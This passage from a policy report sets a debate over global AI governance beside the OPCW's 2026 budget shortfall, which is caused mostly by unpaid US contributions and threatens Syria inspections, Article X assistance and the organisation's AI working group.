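Bostrom's other proposal, stronger global governance, has met resistance too. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called for an international institution to govern AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) replies that treating AI like nuclear weapons inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector. Chemistry already has a sector body with nearly worldwide membership, and its recent troubles show that even limited global governance can be fragile.

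*US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 the OPCW's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states that the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget. Most of the gap comes from the United States. The weapons expert Greg Koblentz, quoted in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026), said that by October the country had paid only 20% of its €17 million contribution for the year. That would leave about €13.6 million unpaid, roughly two-thirds of the €20 million shortfall given in TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026).

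The US State Department would not discuss specific payments but said it cared about both the OPCW fulfilling its mission and efficient use of the budget, according to Head Topics' *OPCW事務局長が財政危機を表明 米国拠出金未納が主因* (2026).

The OPCW has already spent its €8 million reserve. Dallafior told staff that operational activities, including training for member states and deployments to Syria, would pause in December while managers revised their plans for 2027. El Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027* (2026) reports that the OPCW may suspend activities from 1 January 2027, which could disrupt inspections, investigations in Ukraine and the response to any new emergency. Germany gave €1.4 million and Spain €350,000 in November, but both gifts are for specific purposes and can't fill the gap in general funding.

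Much of the inspection work in Syria remains to be done. The OPCW (2026) reported in the spring that more than 100 locations may have been involved in the country's chemical weapons programme. Its staff had visited 20 of them since March 2025 and collected 19 samples. At that pace, visiting the remaining 80 or more would take over four years.

The shortage also makes it harder to act on the advice of the OPCW's AI working group. The group wants the organisation to have access to data scientists, software engineers and secure computers, and wants designated laboratories to help judge new detection methods. The European Union and the United States paid for the group's work.

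These cuts would hardly affect a lone poisoner in a rich country, because the local police and hospitals don't depend on the OPCW. Poorer countries would lose more, because a country with few specialists of its own may have nobody else to ask for help. Article X of the Convention lets a member request help against chemical weapons, including detectors, protective equipment and medical treatment. The OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026) describes the assistance its staff gave in 2025.
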